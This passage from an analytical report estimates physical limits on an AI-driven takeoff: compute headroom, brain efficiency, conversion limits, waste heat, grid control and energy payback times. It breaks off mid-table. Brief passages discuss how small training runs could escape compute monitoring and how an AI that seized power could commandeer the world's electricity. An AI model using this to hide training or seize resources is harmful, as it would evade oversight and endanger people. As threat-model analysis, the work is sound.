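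Both limits depend on how much energy a computer contains, whereas the Landauer limit depends on how much it uses up. So they can't be used to convert watts into a ceiling, and some other constraint nearly always applies long before they do. A one-kilogram computer that ran at Lloyd's limit and erased one bit per operation at room temperature would give off 1.6 × 10³⁰ watts of heat, about 4,000 times the output of the Sun. It would also have to turn all of its own matter into energy. If only chemical energy were available, at about 3 × 10⁷ joules per kilogram, Lloyd's formula would still allow 2 × 10⁴¹ operations per second, some 25 orders of magnitude more than a present-day chip performs. These limits could matter for how quickly one step of a calculation can follow another, or for how much a very advanced reversible computer could do, but they have almost no bearing on a takeoff in this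 century.

### How much room is left for growth

In a research note it describes as rough, Forethought estimates how far effective compute could rise before reaching physical limits. Better chip technology could add about 6 orders of magnitude, for the reasons above. Producing and powering more chips could add about 5 on Earth, and 9 more if solar collectors captured the Sun's whole output. Better software could add about 12. These gains multiply, so their orders of magnitude add, for a total of about 23 on Earth and 32 with all the Sun's energy.

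Forethought's estimate for chip production starts from AI's share of world electricity, which it puts at 0.1 to 0.3%. Forethought assumes that this share could rise a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could multiply the energy supply by 3,000, for a combined factor of 300,000. But 3,000 is more than panels on land could deliver, and it is a multiple of total energy use, whereas AI's share is a share of electricity. World electricity generation averages about 3.6 TW, and panels on land could generate 6 PW, about 1,700 times as much. With the same hundredfold rise in AI's share, the factor is 170,000, or 5.2 orders of magnitude. The two errors nearly cancel, so Forethought's estimate of 5 orders of magnitude still holds. They don't cancel for the Sun's whole output, where measuring against electricity generation gives a total of about 16 orders of magnitude, compared with Forethought's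 14.

Software is different from the other two because no law of physics fixes how much energy a given ability requires. Forethought instead compares AI training with human learning. It assumes that a person's lifetime learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, based on a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for 30 years. It expected the training of a future model, GPT-6, to take 10²⁹. If each of the model's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, software could improve by 5 orders of magnitude before it learned as efficiently as a person.

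Human learning is presumably not optimal either. People spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, much of their learning material is poor, and evolution found the brain's methods by blind search. Forethought allows another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for these inefficiencies, which brings the total to between 9 and 15, with a midpoint of 12.

### Checking the software estimate against recent models

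The assumption of 10²⁹ operations now looks far too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some of the most capable models anywhere. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from the results of its attempts, and many of the models used considerably less. Some may have used more. In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's largest models, took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that a successor still to come will take 1.5 × 10²⁷.

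A training run of 10²⁶ operations is 2 orders of magnitude above human learning. If 2 replaces 5 in Forethought's calculation and nothing else changes, the room for better software falls to between 6 and 12 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 9. Nesov's larger guesses would put the midpoint at about 9.5 or 10. The comparison is loose because today's models know far more than any person but still do some things worse than a skilled one. If they fall short of the human level Forethought had in mind, the gap is wider than 2 orders of magnitude.

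The ceiling stays the same despite the smaller number, because Forethought's figures are measured from AI's current efficiency. If AI is closer to human efficiency than expected, less improvement remains before it reaches the same limit. That limit depends on the estimated 4 to 10 orders of magnitude of improvement beyond human learning, and the upper end of that range is hard to believe. It would mean learning what a person learns in a lifetime with 10¹⁴ operations, which a B200 could perform in a fiftieth of a second. The human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, so a network of that size could adjust each connection only about once during training. At the lower end, the same learning would take 10²⁰ operations, or about six hours on one chip at its peak speed. That would still be extraordinary, but no argument as simple as counting connections rules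 it out.

Software progress is also difficult to measure, because analysts infer it from how well models perform, and different measures of performance give different answers. One measure is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text or code before reinforcement learning begins. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. But capability tests have not shown an equal acceleration, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Conversely, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, yet their scores on Anthropic's index of capability tests rose from 130 to 133 to 140. An estimate of software headroom based on one of these measures may therefore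 not hold for the other.

Adding software gains to hardware gains is also not entirely reliable. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many software improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, one improvement makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A lab with a fixed supply of chips might therefore gain less from such improvements than measurements of past progress suggest. Davidson expects the effect to be small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, at close to the scale they use. But nobody knows how software gains would change with scale over the 20 or so orders of magnitude in Forethought's total.

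### The dispute over brain efficiency

The human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second on about 20 watts, or 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, around five times as many as the newest chips. Forethought's limit is nearly 6 orders of magnitude higher than the brain's efficiency. If computers could get close to that limit, an AI as efficient as the brain could still become far more efficient through better hardware alone.

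The engineer Jacob Cannell argued that most of this gap is an illusion. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Cannell claimed that the brain is already on the physical frontier of speed, energy efficiency and memory bandwidth, so no device could do better on one of these without doing worse on another. Part of the argument is that signals lose energy as they travel along wires or nerve fibers, which the Landauer limit leaves out. Reliability also requires energy. An ordinary switch that thermal noise may upset only once in 10¹⁵ tries needs an energy barrier of about 35 kT, fifty times the Landauer limit. Cannell concluded that by the time AI matched the brain, its builders would have used up most of the possible hardware gains, so takeoff would be slower. Cannell was arguing against the scenario, associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an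 AI slightly smarter than people quickly makes itself vastly smarter on the hardware it already has.

Several critics questioned the importance of the physics more than the physics itself. A commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* doubted some of the claims about signal losses but did not think they mattered. If an AI as capable as a person used 1,000 times as much power as a brain, it would draw 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $2 an hour, less than the minimum wage in the United States. Electricity is also only a small part of the cost of computing, most of which goes on chips and buildings. Cannell agreed that energy would not hold back the first human-level systems, but expected it to seriously constrain anything far beyond them.

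That position is right about the number of AIs that could run. Cannell estimated that a human-level AI on graphics chips might need about 1 kilowatt. At that rate, all the world's electricity could run 3.6 billion of them, and running more would require new power stations. At 20 watts each, roughly what the brain uses, the number rises to 180 billion. If the brain is near the practical limit of efficiency, better hardware could not raise the number much further.

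Available power is a much weaker limit on ability than on computation. One critic compared SpaceX's staff with an equal number of 14-year-olds, who consume about as much food energy but can't build rockets. Cannell correctly attributed the difference to knowledge and training, both of which AI systems can gain without using more power afterwards. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* includes an objection that leads to a similar conclusion. Estimates of the brain's computing power usually count the operations needed to simulate its mechanisms rather than those needed to do its tasks. Simulating a person who multiplies two numbers might take 10¹⁵ operations or more, while a chip can multiply them in one.

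Even if Cannell is right about hardware, better software could still cause a sudden rise in capability, so the argument for a slow takeoff also needs the separate claim that software has little room to improve. Cannell did make that claim, arguing that brains and artificial neural networks both already learn about as efficiently as possible. Recent evidence counts against it. Labs can train leading models with a thousandth of the computation that Forethought expected, so evidently the estimates of how much computation a given ability requires were too high, or software has improved a great deal, or both.

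The same evidence weakens another argument from the dispute, that a dangerous AI project's power demand would reveal it. At a realistic 10¹² operations per joule, a training run of 10²⁶ operations uses 10¹⁴ joules. Spread over three months, that is about 13 megawatts, no more than a medium-sized factory might draw. backslashN considers such small training runs bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. Nesov replies that it depends on how much computation the more dangerous abilities turn out to need. A project might be able to hide the training of its first model, though not the running of billions of copies.

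## Allowing for the difficulty of directing energy to one goal

A 50-kiloton nuclear bomb releases about 210 terajoules (1 terajoule is 10¹² joules), as much heat as a large power station produces in 12 hours. The bomb releases it in roughly a microsecond, at a power of about 2 × 10²⁰ watts, which is over a thousand times the power of all the sunlight reaching the Earth. Almost all the energy heats and breaks whatever is nearby, so the bomb's owner couldn't use it to run even a lamp. The power station turns about 40% of its heat into electricity, which can drive any machine the owner connects.

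In the 1970s, engineers at the Los Alamos laboratory studied how to run a power station on bombs. *PACER Program FY-1974 LASL Activity* (Shreffler and Roush, 1974) describes a cavity 300 meters across in an underground salt dome, full of steam at 550 °C and 200 times atmospheric pressure. A 50-kiloton fusion device would explode in it about twice a day. The heat would spread through the steam and travel through pipes to the heat exchangers and turbines of a 2,000-megawatt station. The bombs would have supplied all the energy, and nearly everything else in the design was there to contain, slow and steer it. The planners hoped to make the explosives cheap by producing more than 100,000 a year, enough for about 140 stations, but no station was ever built.

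### Capture, conversion, transport and control

Before energy can serve a purpose, someone has to capture it, convert it into a form that machines can use, transport it to those machines, and control it so that the right amount arrives at the right time. Each step loses some of the energy left by the one before. A station that captures 95% of its fuel's heat, converts 40% of that into electricity, delivers 93% of the electricity through the grid and loses 5% of the rest to faults and badly timed supply puts only about 34% of the fuel's energy to use.

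An upper bound should ignore most of these losses. No law of physics requires a loss in capture or transport. A superconducting line, for example, carries a steady current without resistance. The minimum energy needed for control is tiny, as a calculation below shows. Conversion is the exception, because the second law of thermodynamics limits it however good the machine is.

### Limits on conversion

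Heat carries entropy, a measure of disorder, and work carries none. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, explains waste heat as the energy an engine has to give up in order to get rid of this entropy. Heat Q at absolute temperature T brings in an entropy of Q/T. Suppose an engine takes in heat Q₁ from a source at temperature T₁ and releases heat Q₂ to surroundings at a lower temperature T₂. Nothing can destroy entropy, so Q₂/T₂ has to be at least Q₁/T₁. The engine can turn the rest of the energy into work, and the largest possible share is

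work / heat taken in = 1 − T₂/T₁

The Carnot limit is the largest fraction of heat that an engine can turn into work. With surroundings at 27 °C, it is 64% for steam at 550 °C but only 29% for hot rock at 150 °C, so a joule of geothermal heat from that rock can yield at most half as much work as a joule from the steam could.

An engine reaches the Carnot limit only if heat crosses vanishingly small temperature differences, which would take infinitely long. According to Wright, a standard model of an engine delivers the most power at an efficiency of 1 − √(T₂/T₁). For the steam in the Los Alamos design, this is 40%, close to the 41% that the planned output implies. An upper bound should still use the Carnot limit, since an owner with plenty of equipment could run it slowly and get more work from the same fuel.

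Sunlight comes from a surface at about 6,000 kelvin, for which the Carnot limit is 95%. The true limit is slightly lower, because radiation carries a third more entropy than the same amount of conducted heat. Liao (2018), in *Where and How is Entropy Generated in Solar Energy Conversion Systems?*, derives it by balancing the flows of energy and entropy. Let Tₛ be the Sun's temperature, T the absorber's, and σ the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. Each square meter of the absorber takes in σTₛ⁴ watts and emits σT⁴, while the entropy flows are (4/3)σTₛ³ in and (4/3)σT³ out. The device has to get rid of the surplus entropy as heat at temperature T, which uses up (4/3)σT(Tₛ³ − T³) watts. Subtracting this from the net energy gained and dividing by σTₛ⁴ gives

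maximum efficiency = 1 − (4/3)(T/Tₛ) + (1/3)(T/Tₛ)⁴

For an absorber at 300 kelvin, this comes to 93.3%, which physicists call the Landsberg limit. Wright warns that the formula assumes light from every direction, so it doesn't describe an ordinary panel, which receives sunlight from a small disc in the sky. For the formula to apply, mirrors or lenses would have to concentrate the light as much as optics allows.

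Simpler devices have lower limits. A solar cell with one light-absorbing layer wastes photons that carry too little energy to free an electron, and turns the surplus energy of higher-energy photons into heat. *A Review on the Scientific and Technological Breakthroughs in Thermal Emission Engineering* (2024) puts the efficiency limit of such a cell at about 30%. Fully concentrated sunlight raises the limit to 40.7%, and an infinite stack of layers, each tuned to a different color, could reach 86.8%, according to *Thermodynamic Limits of Energy Harvesting from Outgoing Thermal Radiation* (2017).

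A black absorber that feeds an ideal heat engine does nearly as well as the infinite stack. A hotter absorber makes the engine more efficient but also radiates more energy back toward the Sun. The best compromise is about 2,544 kelvin, where the absorber loses 3% of the energy and the engine turns 88% of the rest into work. Raizen, Barr and Helal (2026), in *Photonic Maxwell's demon as an energy resource*, propose reducing that loss with a box, not yet built, whose walls let in visible light. A black surface converts the light to infrared, which the walls trap. If a trapped photon has a 1% chance of reaching a solar cell on each pass, walls that reflect 99.9% of the infrared would let the cell capture about 91% of the light.

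| Energy source and device | Highest possible efficiency |
|---|---|
| Rock at 150 °C, ideal heat engine | 29% |
| Steam at 550 °C, ideal heat engine | 64% |
| Ordinary sunlight, cell with one layer | About 30% |
| Concentrated sunlight, cell with one layer | 40.7% |
| Concentrated sunlight, black absorber and ideal heat engine | 85.4% |
| Concentrated sunlight, infinitely many layers | 86.8% |
| Concentrated sunlight, any device | 93.3% |

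Going from 30% to 93.3% roughly triples the output, which is 1.6 doublings. If the economy doubled every year, using one figure instead of the other would change the minimum takeoff time by about 20 months.

### Why several flows yield less than their sum

An analyst who adds up energy sources assumes that all the energy can serve one goal. For example, a hypothetical robot factory draws on sunlight, hot rock and an oil field, each releasing 100 megawatts.

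| Megawatts | Sunlight | Hot rock | Oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Captured | 80 | 60 | 90 |
| After conversion | 20 (electricity) | 60 (heat) | 80 (fuel) |
| Delivered to the factory | 18 | 45 | 72 |

The solar farm needs panels and a power line, the hot rock needs wells and insulated pipes, and the oil needs pumps, a refinery and tankers. Hardly any of this equipment can be used with another source. Only 135 of the 300 megawatts reach the factory.

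Making one robot a day takes 3 megawatts of electricity, 2 of heat at 150 °C and 1 of fuel. The available electricity is enough for 6 robots a day, the heat for 22 and the fuel for 72. The factory can therefore make only 6 a day, which uses 36 megawatts, or 12% of what the sources release. Doubling the solar farm would double the factory's output, but doubling the oil supply would not increase it.

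The owner could burn the spare fuel in a generator, which at 40% efficiency would raise output to nearly 14 robots a day. An upper bound has to assume perfect conversion between all the flows. The sunlight could then supply 93 megawatts of work and the hot rock 29. The oil could supply nearly 100, since an ideal fuel cell wouldn't have to burn it first. One robot a day needs 4 megawatts of work as electricity and fuel, plus about 0.6 to run an ideal heat pump. The bound is therefore about 48 robots a day, eight times the original output. A shortage of one kind of energy can explain why a real factory falls short of the bound, but it can't lower the bound unless physics rules out making that kind from another.

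Nobody can easily make one chemical element from another, so a shortage of one element can slow a machine that copies itself. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas compared published designs for microscopic self-copying machines with the living matter they might consume. He reports that sulfur makes up about 4 to 8% of the machines' weight but only 0.2% of the human body's, so a machine that had to collect enough sulfur might take 19 to 41 times as long to copy itself. Freitas calls these designs primitive, and a design with less sulfur would avoid much of the delay.

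### What limits control

Directing energy takes information, such as how fast a turbine is spinning, and using information takes some energy. The basic limit, according to *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012), is that reacting to a system lets a controller remove at most as much extra entropy as it has information about that system, with both measured in the same units.

 

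The energy involved is correspondingly small. *General achievable bound of extractable work under feedback control* (2014) shows that a controller can gain at most kT ln 2 of work from each bit it acquires, which equals the Landauer limit for erasing a bit. In *Energetic cost of feedback control*, Ehrich, Still and Sivak (2022) calculated the least work needed to run the controller itself. They modeled a tiny particle in a trap, with a controller that keeps moving the trap to the particle's latest position. Each adjustment takes at least kT times the information it adds about the particle's position. More precise control takes more work, but a controller that predicts the particle's movements well needs less.

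For machines of ordinary size, the minimum energy needed to control them is negligible. If 10 billion robots each acted on a trillion bits of sensor data per second, the thermodynamic minimum for controlling all of them at room temperature would be about 29 watts. Real computers use vastly more, but the serious difficulties are missing sensors, slow switches, delays and mistakes.

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power in about 90 seconds, although neither country was short of energy. According to the engineering site Digital Substation, Spain lost 25.6 gigawatts and took 16 hours to restore supply, while Portugal lost 5.9 gigawatts and took 12 hours. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, blames a combination of many factors, including poor voltage control.

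ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the final seconds. At 12:32:57, 355 megawatts of generation disconnected near Granada. Another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 more across several provinces a second after that. These losses equaled only about 8% of Spain's demand. But generators also help hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing work. As they disconnected, the voltage rose further, which made more disconnect. By 12:33:21 Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco.

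Spain had equipment that could have lowered the voltage. At 12:32, only 58% of its shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, were in use, and operators had to connect the others by hand, which took too long. Many wind and solar plants ran in a mode that did not respond to voltage, and many protective devices had unsuitable settings. An automatic system disconnected customers, but that measure is designed for a shortage of power and could not correct excess voltage.

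How much a delay matters depends on how fast a disturbance grows. If it doubles every second, it will have grown by only 7% when a controller reacts after a tenth of a second, but about a thousandfold if the controller takes ten seconds. AI systems could react much faster than human operators, but valves and switches would still take time to move, and a signal in an optical fiber takes a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the Earth. A bomb explodes too fast to be controlled this way, since even light travels only 300 meters in a microsecond.

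ENTSO-E thinks that existing technology could prevent a similar blackout. Such technology could also prevent most other losses from poor control, so to set an upper bound, we should assume that AI systems will avoid them.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, including the part that does useful work. A computer turns almost all its electricity into heat, and a truck's motion warms its brakes, its tires and the air. More efficient conversion therefore gives more work for the same heat, but people still have to get rid of that heat.

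A surface at absolute temperature T radiates at most σT⁴ watts per square meter. At 350 kelvin (77 °C), a reasonable temperature for a working computer chip, the maximum is about 850 watts. In space, a one-gigawatt data center would need about 1.2 square kilometers of radiating surface at this temperature, and one petawatt (PW) would need 1.2 million, roughly the area of South Africa. A radiator at 700 kelvin would radiate 16 times as much per square meter, but an engine would have a smaller temperature difference to work with. For steam at 550 °C, the Carnot limit on efficiency falls from 57% with a radiator at 350 kelvin to 15% with one at 700.

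Heat also makes power hard to concentrate in one place. The heat that a block of machinery produces grows with its volume, but the heat it can radiate grows only with its surface area. Freitas puts the power needs of proposed molecular machines at 10⁵ to 10⁹ watts per cubic meter. Even at 10⁵ watts per cubic meter, a solid cube cooled only by radiation at 350 kelvin could be no more than about 5 centimeters wide. Flowing water or air could cool a larger block by carrying the heat elsewhere, but the Earth as a whole can lose heat only by radiating it into space.

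Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate how much waste heat would warm a planet. Sunlight arrives at S = 1,360 watts per square meter, and the Earth reflects a fraction A, about 0.3. Spread over the whole sphere, the sunlight that the Earth absorbs is S(1 − A)/4. If machines add Q watts per square meter, the temperature rises from T₀ by an amount ΔT until the outgoing radiation balances the total:

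ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1

Using one petawatt, about 50 times present energy use, would release 2 watts of heat per square meter of the Earth's surface. With an average surface temperature T₀ of 288 kelvin, this would warm the Earth by about 0.6 °C. Present energy use adds 0.04 watts per square meter, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have emitted.

The formula leaves out feedbacks, such as the additional water vapor that warm air holds. It gives 0.36 °C of warming for 1.2 watts per square meter, the level projected for the United States and western Europe in 2100, whereas climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. The effect on the whole planet could be larger still. If doubling carbon dioxide warms the Earth by 3 °C, a common estimate, one petawatt of heat would eventually warm it by about 1.5 °C.

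The table applies the formula to three temperature thresholds that Balbi and Lingam take from other research.

| Added heat | Multiple of present energy use | Warming before feedbacks | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 PW | About 500 | 6 °C | Worldwide collapse of biodiversity |
| 22 PW | About 1,100 | 12 °C | Large regions too hot for humans and most other mammals |
| 88 PW | About 4,300 | 42 °C | The planet starts to lose its water |

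Balbi and Lingam conclude that an Earth-like planet whose energy use grew by 1% a year would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. A takeoff could reach that point far sooner. An economy whose energy use doubled every year from today's level would pass the 6 °C threshold in about nine years if it ran on fission or fusion.

They also calculate the most power a civilization could use while its planet stayed habitable, and get the equivalent of 0.3 to 1 PW. This seems far too low, since by their own formula 1 PW causes only 0.6 °C of warming. They probably entered the sunlight limits as multiples of what the Earth receives instead of in watts per square meter.

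### Why solar power adds less heat

Fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise have stayed inside atomic nuclei, so all of it adds heat to the Earth. Sunlight reaches the Earth anyway, so a solar panel adds heat only by absorbing light that would otherwise have gone back into space. Balbi and Lingam calculate that replacing a surface that reflects 30% of sunlight with a perfectly black panel adds 0.3 watts of heat for each watt of sunlight the panel absorbs.

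The advantage is smaller per watt of electricity. A black panel with 25% efficiency adds 1.2 watts of heat for each watt of electricity, compared with 2.5 watts for a fusion station with 40% efficiency. The panel may add almost no heat over dark ground or sea, which reflect little light anyway. Wind and water power add none directly, because the energy of moving air and water would have turned into heat regardless. Sunlight beamed to the Earth from collectors in space would, like fusion, add all of its energy as heat.

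If black panels covered the whole planet and absorbed all 174 PW of sunlight, the Earth would warm by 27 °C according to the formula. Releasing the same power by fusion would warm it by about 72 °C. Solar power therefore raises the heat limit substantially but does not remove it.

People could also offset waste heat by reflecting sunlight, for instance with particles in the upper atmosphere or shades in space. Canceling one petawatt would require reflecting a little under 1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The heat limit is therefore less strict than the Carnot limit, though the shades would block some of a solar-powered economy's energy supply.

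### Heat and self-replicating machines

Waste heat can slow growth as well as cap its final size. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999), Freitas used the Earth's heat balance to estimate a limit on the total mass of microscopic robots that could be active at once. The 2000 paper extends the argument to how fast such robots could multiply by copying themselves out of living matter, a scenario known as gray goo. If each robot took 100 seconds to copy itself and heat were not a constraint, one robot's descendants could convert the biosphere in about two hours.

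Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of robots gives off about 100 megajoules of heat, so the last doubling of the robot population releases about 5 × 10²³ joules. If the Earth warms by 4 °C, it radiates about 10 PW more than before. With that much warming, the last doubling must take at least about 20 months for the Earth to radiate the heat away. Faster robots would heat the planet more, which Freitas regards as a partial safeguard because satellites could detect them sooner.

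Once the robots reach the heat limit, their growth stops being exponential. Their total power can't rise, so each doubling takes about twice as long as the one before. In one of Freitas's examples, robots that hold the average surface temperature at 300 kelvin reach the limit when they have converted 0.001% of living matter. Starting from one robot, they get there in less than three hours, after about 95 doublings. The last 17 doublings take about seven months.

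These times are proportional to the heat per kilogram. Freitas cites an estimate by Drexler that nearly reversible manufacturing could in theory cut this heat to 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, which would shorten the 20 months to about 14 hours. Freitas knew of no design that could do this. So 20 months is a sensible estimate for machines that engineers can foresee, but it isn't a physical limit.

Peter McCluskey objected that robots could move heat from the places where they were feeding to places they had already consumed. The average temperature could then rise above what the feeding robots could stand, though the planet would still have to radiate all the heat. He also raised a more serious objection, that the robots could cut living things into pieces, which takes little energy, and process the remains later. They would then have killed people long before releasing most of the heat. Other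 kinds of takeoff raise the same issue, because a machine economy might gain decisive power over people while using far less energy than its physical maximum.

### Competing users and a single controller

AI has to share the available power with homes, factories, farms and transport. Forethought puts AI's share at 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, or about 4 to 11 gigawatts. This combines two estimates from March 2025, that data centers used 1 to 1.5% of the world's electricity and that AI accounted for 10 to 20% of that. AI's share has surely grown since. The hundredfold rise that Forethought considers possible would raise it to 10 to 30%, or 360 to 1,100 gigawatts at today's level of generation.

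That range is a judgment about what is plausible, and it doesn't account for regulation or other human constraints. The United States devoted a larger share, about 40% of its economic output, to the war in 1944, but it had one government and broad public support for the goal. AI companies have to outbid other users for power and compete with one another. If five companies divided AI's power equally, none could use more than a fifth of it for its largest project.

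AI's electricity use can grow faster than the total supply, because a data center can buy the electricity a closing factory no longer needs, without a new power station. The starting power in the time formula therefore has to include whatever AI developers could buy or seize. If AI's share is 0.2%, taking over all the world's electricity would multiply the electricity available to AI by 500, or about nine doublings, without any increase in generation.

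A single controller, such as a world government or an AI system that had seized power, could in principle make this change without outbidding anyone. But computing with all of that electricity would take about 3.6 billion chips at 1,000 watts each, far more than exist, so for a while chips would be the scarcest input, as electricity was in the robot factory. The controller would also need to leave enough electricity for the mines, factories and power stations it depended on.

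Unified control could prevent some of the failures that divided ownership makes more likely. Before the 2025 blackout, Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines while Portugal allowed only 420, and the owners of many generators had chosen protective settings that did not suit the grid as a whole. A single operator could have made these limits and settings consistent, but it would still have needed fast switches and reliable sensors.

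A controller could decide how much warming to accept, but it could not change the Carnot limit, the speed of signals or the rate at which a surface radiates. A controller that wanted to preserve most of the living world would have to keep added heat well below 10 PW, unless it also shaded the Earth. One that needed only its machines to survive might accept 88 PW or more, which would leave room for at least three further doublings.

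## Bounding growth by the time energy systems take to repay their energy

Building a solar panel or a power station takes energy, and this limits how fast an energy supply can grow. Suppose a solar panel delivers 100 watts on average and takes a gigajoule to make, counting everything from the mine to the finished panel. It produces that gigajoule in 10 million seconds, or about 116 days, which is its energy payback time. Even if the owner used all the electricity to make more panels and nothing else limited production, each panel could supply the energy for at most one new panel every 116 days.

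More generally, let P be the power an energy system delivers and T the energy it takes to build each watt of it. A joule per watt is a second, so T is also the payback time. If all the output goes into expansion, the system gains P/T watts every second. Its growth rate λ therefore cannot exceed

λ = 1/T

and its doubling time is at least T ln 2, or about 0.69T. The panels in the example could double in 80 days instead of 116 because the new ones start contributing before the old ones have paid for themselves.

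The limit applies to an energy source that must power its own growth. An economy with plenty of coal-fired power stations could build solar panels faster than the limit allows for a while by using coal power.

### Payback times today

Readers of *The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought's research on how fast automated industry could grow, argued about energy payback times. One cited a review that found solar panels take 1 to 4 years to repay the energy used to make them, and a study that found a wind turbine in Brazil takes about half a year. The reader concluded that a solar-powered factory would need at least a year to copy itself, and called this a hard limit. Another replied that no law of physics requires a year, since some plant species double in a day or two. The first reader mostly agreed, saying that solar panels can't become much more efficient but could take much less energy to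 make, until they became too fragile to survive a windstorm.

The fourth post in Binder's series on the AI industrial explosion, published in 2026, works out how far this could go. It starts with payback times for US industry in 2017, assuming that robots and computers had replaced the workers. The table lists them alongside the readers' figures and a rough estimate for nuclear power.

| Energy system | Payback time | Shortest doubling time |
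|---|---|---|
| Solar panels, published estimates | 1–4 years | 8 months to 2.8 years |
| Solar electricity in an electrified US economy | 1.6 years | 13 months |
| Wind turbine in Brazil | 6 months | 4 months |
| US oil and gas extraction | 40 days | 4 weeks |
| US electricity, 2017 mix | 30 days | 3 weeks |
| Nuclear reactor, steel and concrete only | 10 days | 1 week |

These figures are not fully comparable. The 30 days for US electricity counts only the electricity needed to expand the electricity supply, and leaves out the oil and gas burned in the process. In the electrified economy, electricity replaces those fuels, which partly explains why the payback time rises to 1.6 years. Binder finds that published estimates of the payback time based on embodied energy are around a year for present-day energy production methods.

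The nuclear estimate is for a one-gigawatt reactor of a 1970s type, which took about 40,000 tonnes of steel and 450,000 tonnes of concrete. At 13 megajoules per kilogram of steel and 0.8 per kilogram of concrete, making those materials would take about 880 terajoules, or ten days of the reactor's output. Turbines, fuel and construction work would add much more.

### The least energy a material can take

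An object's embodied energy is its mass multiplied by the energy needed to make each kilogram of its material. Thermodynamics sets a minimum for the energy per kilogram, called the Gibbs floor. Making iron, for example, requires separating iron oxide into iron and oxygen, which takes at least 6.6 megajoules per kilogram of iron at room temperature. The Gibbs floor for aluminum, which binds oxygen more tightly, is 29 megajoules per kilogram.

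Binder compared the Gibbs floors of 123 materials with the energy industry uses to make them. Most of the floors lie between a few and a few tens of megajoules per kilogram. The best iron and aluminum plants already come within a factor of about two of the floor, and decades of engineering have hardly changed that. Getting closer usually takes more elaborate equipment, which also takes energy to build.

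The Gibbs floor is negative for 11 of the materials, meaning that the chemistry could in principle release energy. Copper is one of them, because its ore contains sulfur that releases energy when it oxidizes. But a mine has to dig up and crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, and Binder's design allows 37 megajoules per kilogram for the finished metal. The Gibbs floor is a secure lower limit for every material, but for some it is far below the energy use any factory could achieve.

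Since energy per kilogram can't fall much, a large cut in payback time has to come from using less material. Most of a present-day panel's mass is there to keep it working outdoors for decades. The online writer lorentz manifold points out that much of the energy goes into the glass.

### A panel designed to last one year

Binder's design replaces the glass panel with a plastic film that robots unroll over the ground and fasten with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square meter, roughly a hundredth as much as an ordinary panel, and is less than a tenth of a millimeter thick. Two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light very strongly, turn sunlight into electricity. Each layer needs to be only half a micrometer thick to absorb about 99% of the light it can use, and together they weigh less than 5 grams per square meter. Nearly everything else protects these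 layers or holds the film in place.

Making a square meter of film takes 4.1 megajoules. Plastic sheets account for almost half of that, and the thin layers of aluminum oxide that keep out moisture account for another 30%. With an average output of 40 watts per square meter, the film takes 28 hours to generate the energy used to make it. Without the plastic, staples and moisture barriers, it would take about 3 hours, but the perovskite would not survive outdoors for long.

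The film would last one year instead of the usual 25. In an economy that doubles every two weeks, about 95% of the equipment is less than 60 days old, so losing the older equipment would hardly slow growth. In an interview with Moorhouse, Binder explained why such an economy would want cheap, disposable infrastructure. The economy would still have to replace that infrastructure after growth stopped. If a complete system had a payback time of ten days and lasted a year, replacing it would take about 3% of the system's output.

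Epoch AI could not think of another public study that combines this kind of exploratory engineering with explicit assumptions about AI. Binder assumes abundant robot labor and decades of engineering progress, but no atomically precise manufacturing.

### Storage and distance

A square meter of film also needs about 13 grams of cable to collect the current and 30 grams of equipment to raise the voltage. Including them brings the payback time to 1.7 days for a factory that is beside the panels and runs only while the sun shines.

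To run at night, the factory needs batteries. The energy a battery can store and the energy needed to make its materials both depend on the strength of chemical bonds, so a battery usually takes several times as much energy to make as it can store. Binder chooses batteries that turn iron ore into iron as they charge and let the iron rust as they discharge, because the ore takes very little energy to obtain. These batteries return only about 55% of the energy put into them. Lithium-ion batteries return 85 to 90%, but they need about ten times as much material. Adding enough iron batteries to supply 12 hours of average output, and extra panels to charge them, would raise the payback time from 1.7 to 4.3 days.

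Long power lines add more. Raising the voltage reduces the aluminum a line needs but requires taller towers. The best compromise is about 500,000 volts above and below ground potential, at which each kilowatt carried over a kilometer takes about 3 grams of aluminum and 13 grams of steel.

| Length of power line | Payback without storage (days) | Payback with storage (days) | With storage, at the Gibbs floor (days) |
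|---|---|---|---|
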